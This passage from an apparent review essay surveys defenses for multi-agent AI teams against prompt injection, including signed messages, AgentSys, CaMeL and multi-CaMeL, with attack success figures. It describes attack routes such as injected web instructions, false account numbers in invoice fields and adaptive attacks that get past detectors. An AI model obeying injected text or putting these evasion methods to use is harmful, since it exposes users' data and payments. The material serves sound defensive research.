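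Choosing the best of many designs adds another bias, since a design can score well just because the search for attacks missed its weak point. A new search on the finished design corrects for this. When Nöther and colleagues attacked the finished teams with Gemma, which had played no part in the design, safety scores were between 3.86 and 4.26. Most of the improvement was therefore real, at least against attackers of similar ability.

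Game researchers have the same problem. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that nobody can compute an exact best response in games as large as full-scale poker, so researchers train an opponent to exploit a player and use its winnings as a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win. It also suggests measuring how much training the opponent needs. For an agent team, testers could report the lowest safety score found after 25, 250 and 2,500 attempts. If the score is still falling at 2,500, the search was too short.

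### Signed messages and separate memories

An owner can also reduce the number of attacks that need testing by ruling some out beforehand. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four such defenses on a team of six agents that analyzed financial documents. Together, the defenses cut attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%, where success means that an agent acted outside its permitted role. (The paper's rates for separate groups of attacks imply about 3.2%, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

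One defense gives each agent access only to the tools its role requires. Software outside the language model enforces the limit, so even a fully compromised agent can't use any other tool. This defense stopped every attempt to gain extra privileges, but an agent can still misuse the tools it has. In the bill-paying team, for example, the payment agent could still pay the wrong account.

Another defense has agents sign their messages, so recipients can check who sent them and whether they were altered. Signing cut the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. A compromised agent can still sign a harmful message with its own valid key, even if, as Paul and Nandy argue, an injected instruction can't forge a signature. The web reader, for example, would sign false bank details that it had accepted as true. The messages also carry a record of every contributor,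 which would help if recipients treated anything from a web page as untrusted.

The other two defenses look for suspicious content and unusual patterns of communication. The attacks that still succeeded mostly got past the content checks. Paul and Nandy refined their attacks to beat the agents' original instructions, not the four defenses, and warn that adaptive attackers may do better.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) limits what an agent remembers. The main agent never reads the output of its tools. Before each call, it lists the fields to return, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the output, fills in the fields and then disappears along with everything else it read. If the worker requests another tool that could change something, a second model checks the request without seeing the untrusted text.

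An ordinary agent rereads a hostile instruction every time it makes a decision, so an instruction that arrives early has more chances to work. In tasks with four tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the instruction arrived in the first call, 15% when it arrived in the second, and never when it arrived in the fourth.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, AgentSys cut attack success from 30.66% to 0.78% with GPT-4o-mini. Separate memories alone cut attack success to 2.19%, but also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 63.5% to 56.1%. The full system, which also cleans suspicious text and tries again, succeeded on 64.4% of ordinary tasks.

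Wen and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the defense. A handwritten attack that tried to add an instruction to the returned fields succeeded 1.43% of the time, and an automated search for better wording reached 2.06%. The evaluation gap is at least 1.28 percentage points overall and at least 4.16 points on the banking tasks, where success rose from 2.78% to 6.94%.

A field that accepts any text can still carry an instruction, and even a narrow field can carry a false value. If the bill-paying team reads the account number from an invoice, an attacker can put their own account number there, and it will fit the field. The owner would need to take account numbers from the company's own records.

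### Safe agents in an unsafe team

CaMeL provides a stronger guarantee for a single agent. Before seeing any outside data, one language model reads the user's request and writes a program listing which tools to use. Another model reads the data but can't use tools. Hostile text in the data can influence the program's values or which of its planned branches runs, but it can't add a new action.

The guarantee no longer holds when several such agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three CaMeL agents, in which one read a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator copied text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent private data to the attacker. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every team of this type has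 the same weakness if any tool returns untrusted data, because some request will lead one agent to put that data into another's instructions.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. In the bill-paying team, the planner could send the payment agent the instruction "pay the attached invoice", along with the amount and account number as sealed values that the model writing the payment agent's program can't read. An interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The first agent's program depends only on the user's request, so its instructions to other agents do too, and the same is true of every agent below them.

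Attack success averaged 12.9% over five models with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. But GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero even without a defense, so these attacks were too weak to test the defense on that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still work on it. On industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

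A proof covers only what the software enforces. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out a gap in how CaMeL tracks untrusted data, which Multi-CaMeL inherits. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a web page contains a certain word. If the word is absent, CaMeL still treats the "no" as trusted, even though the page determined it.

### Limiting one agent's influence

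In *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild*, Wang, Shen and colleagues propose SRLA, a system that routes questions among several language models and combines their answers. It treats the models as points in a traffic network, each with a penalty that depends on its errors and how busy it is. The price of anarchy is the factor by which the total penalty rises when each question takes its own best route instead of following the best overall plan. SRLA arranges the routes to keep this factor below a constant, and the researchers use that bound to derive a limit on how much harm any one agent can do.

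Limiting each agent's influence can help protect a team against adaptive attackers. Suppose a team's answer is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and no member has more than 20% of the weight. A compromised agent can then move the answer by at most 20 percentage points, however clever its message is, provided it can't influence the other members. But three compromised agents could move it by up to 60 points. Limiting each agent's weight in a vote also doesn't help if a single agent can make a payment without a vote.

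### Do fixed limits leave a smaller gap?

In the formula for the evaluation gap, a fixed limit shrinks the set of attacks an adaptive attacker can choose from, whereas a detector leaves the whole set available, so the attacker can keep looking for an attack the detector misses. Fixed limits should therefore leave a smaller gap than detectors, as long as they rule out the most damaging attacks.

Three defenses with almost the same results in static tests support this. PIGuard is a detector. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Wen and colleagues measured the static results, and Nasr and colleagues measured the adaptive results for PIGuard and MELON.

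| Defense | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, strongest adaptive attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.85% | 71% |
| MELON | 0.89% | 95% |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 2.06% |

The difference is large, but the comparison isn't fair to the first two. The studies used different language models, and Nasr and colleagues searched much harder for attacks. Wen and colleagues used PAIR, a general-purpose search method. Nobody has reported a human contest against AgentSys.

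Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers have tested most out-of-band defenses mainly with fixed attacks. Narisetty's team tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. A language model can update these rules during a task, so the team designed an adaptive attack to persuade the model that a harmful action was necessary. The original attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent.

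The adaptive attack may have done worse because its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent. It did better than the original on banking tasks, though, at 3.7% compared with 1.9%. An attacker who used the better attack for each type of task would average 4.8%, so the gap is at least 0.6 points, small enough to be chance. The test used one small model and one adaptive attack. Progent also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks under attack from 45% to 27%.

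*INFUSE* (2026) found no clear benefit from simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent that checked an agent's computer commands. In tests on five models, nine of the ten results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defense. These versions left out much of the original designs, so the originals may still work. But the result shows that enforcing rules outside the model isn't enough if the rules still allow harmful actions.

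Narisetty and colleagues left one important attack for future work, in which the attacker uses only actions the rules allow. Suppose the bill-paying team can pay only accounts in the company's supplier records. No message can make it pay any other account, so the attacker's best response might be to get a false account added to the records or have a real supplier paid twice. A test of that rule should start with those attacks.
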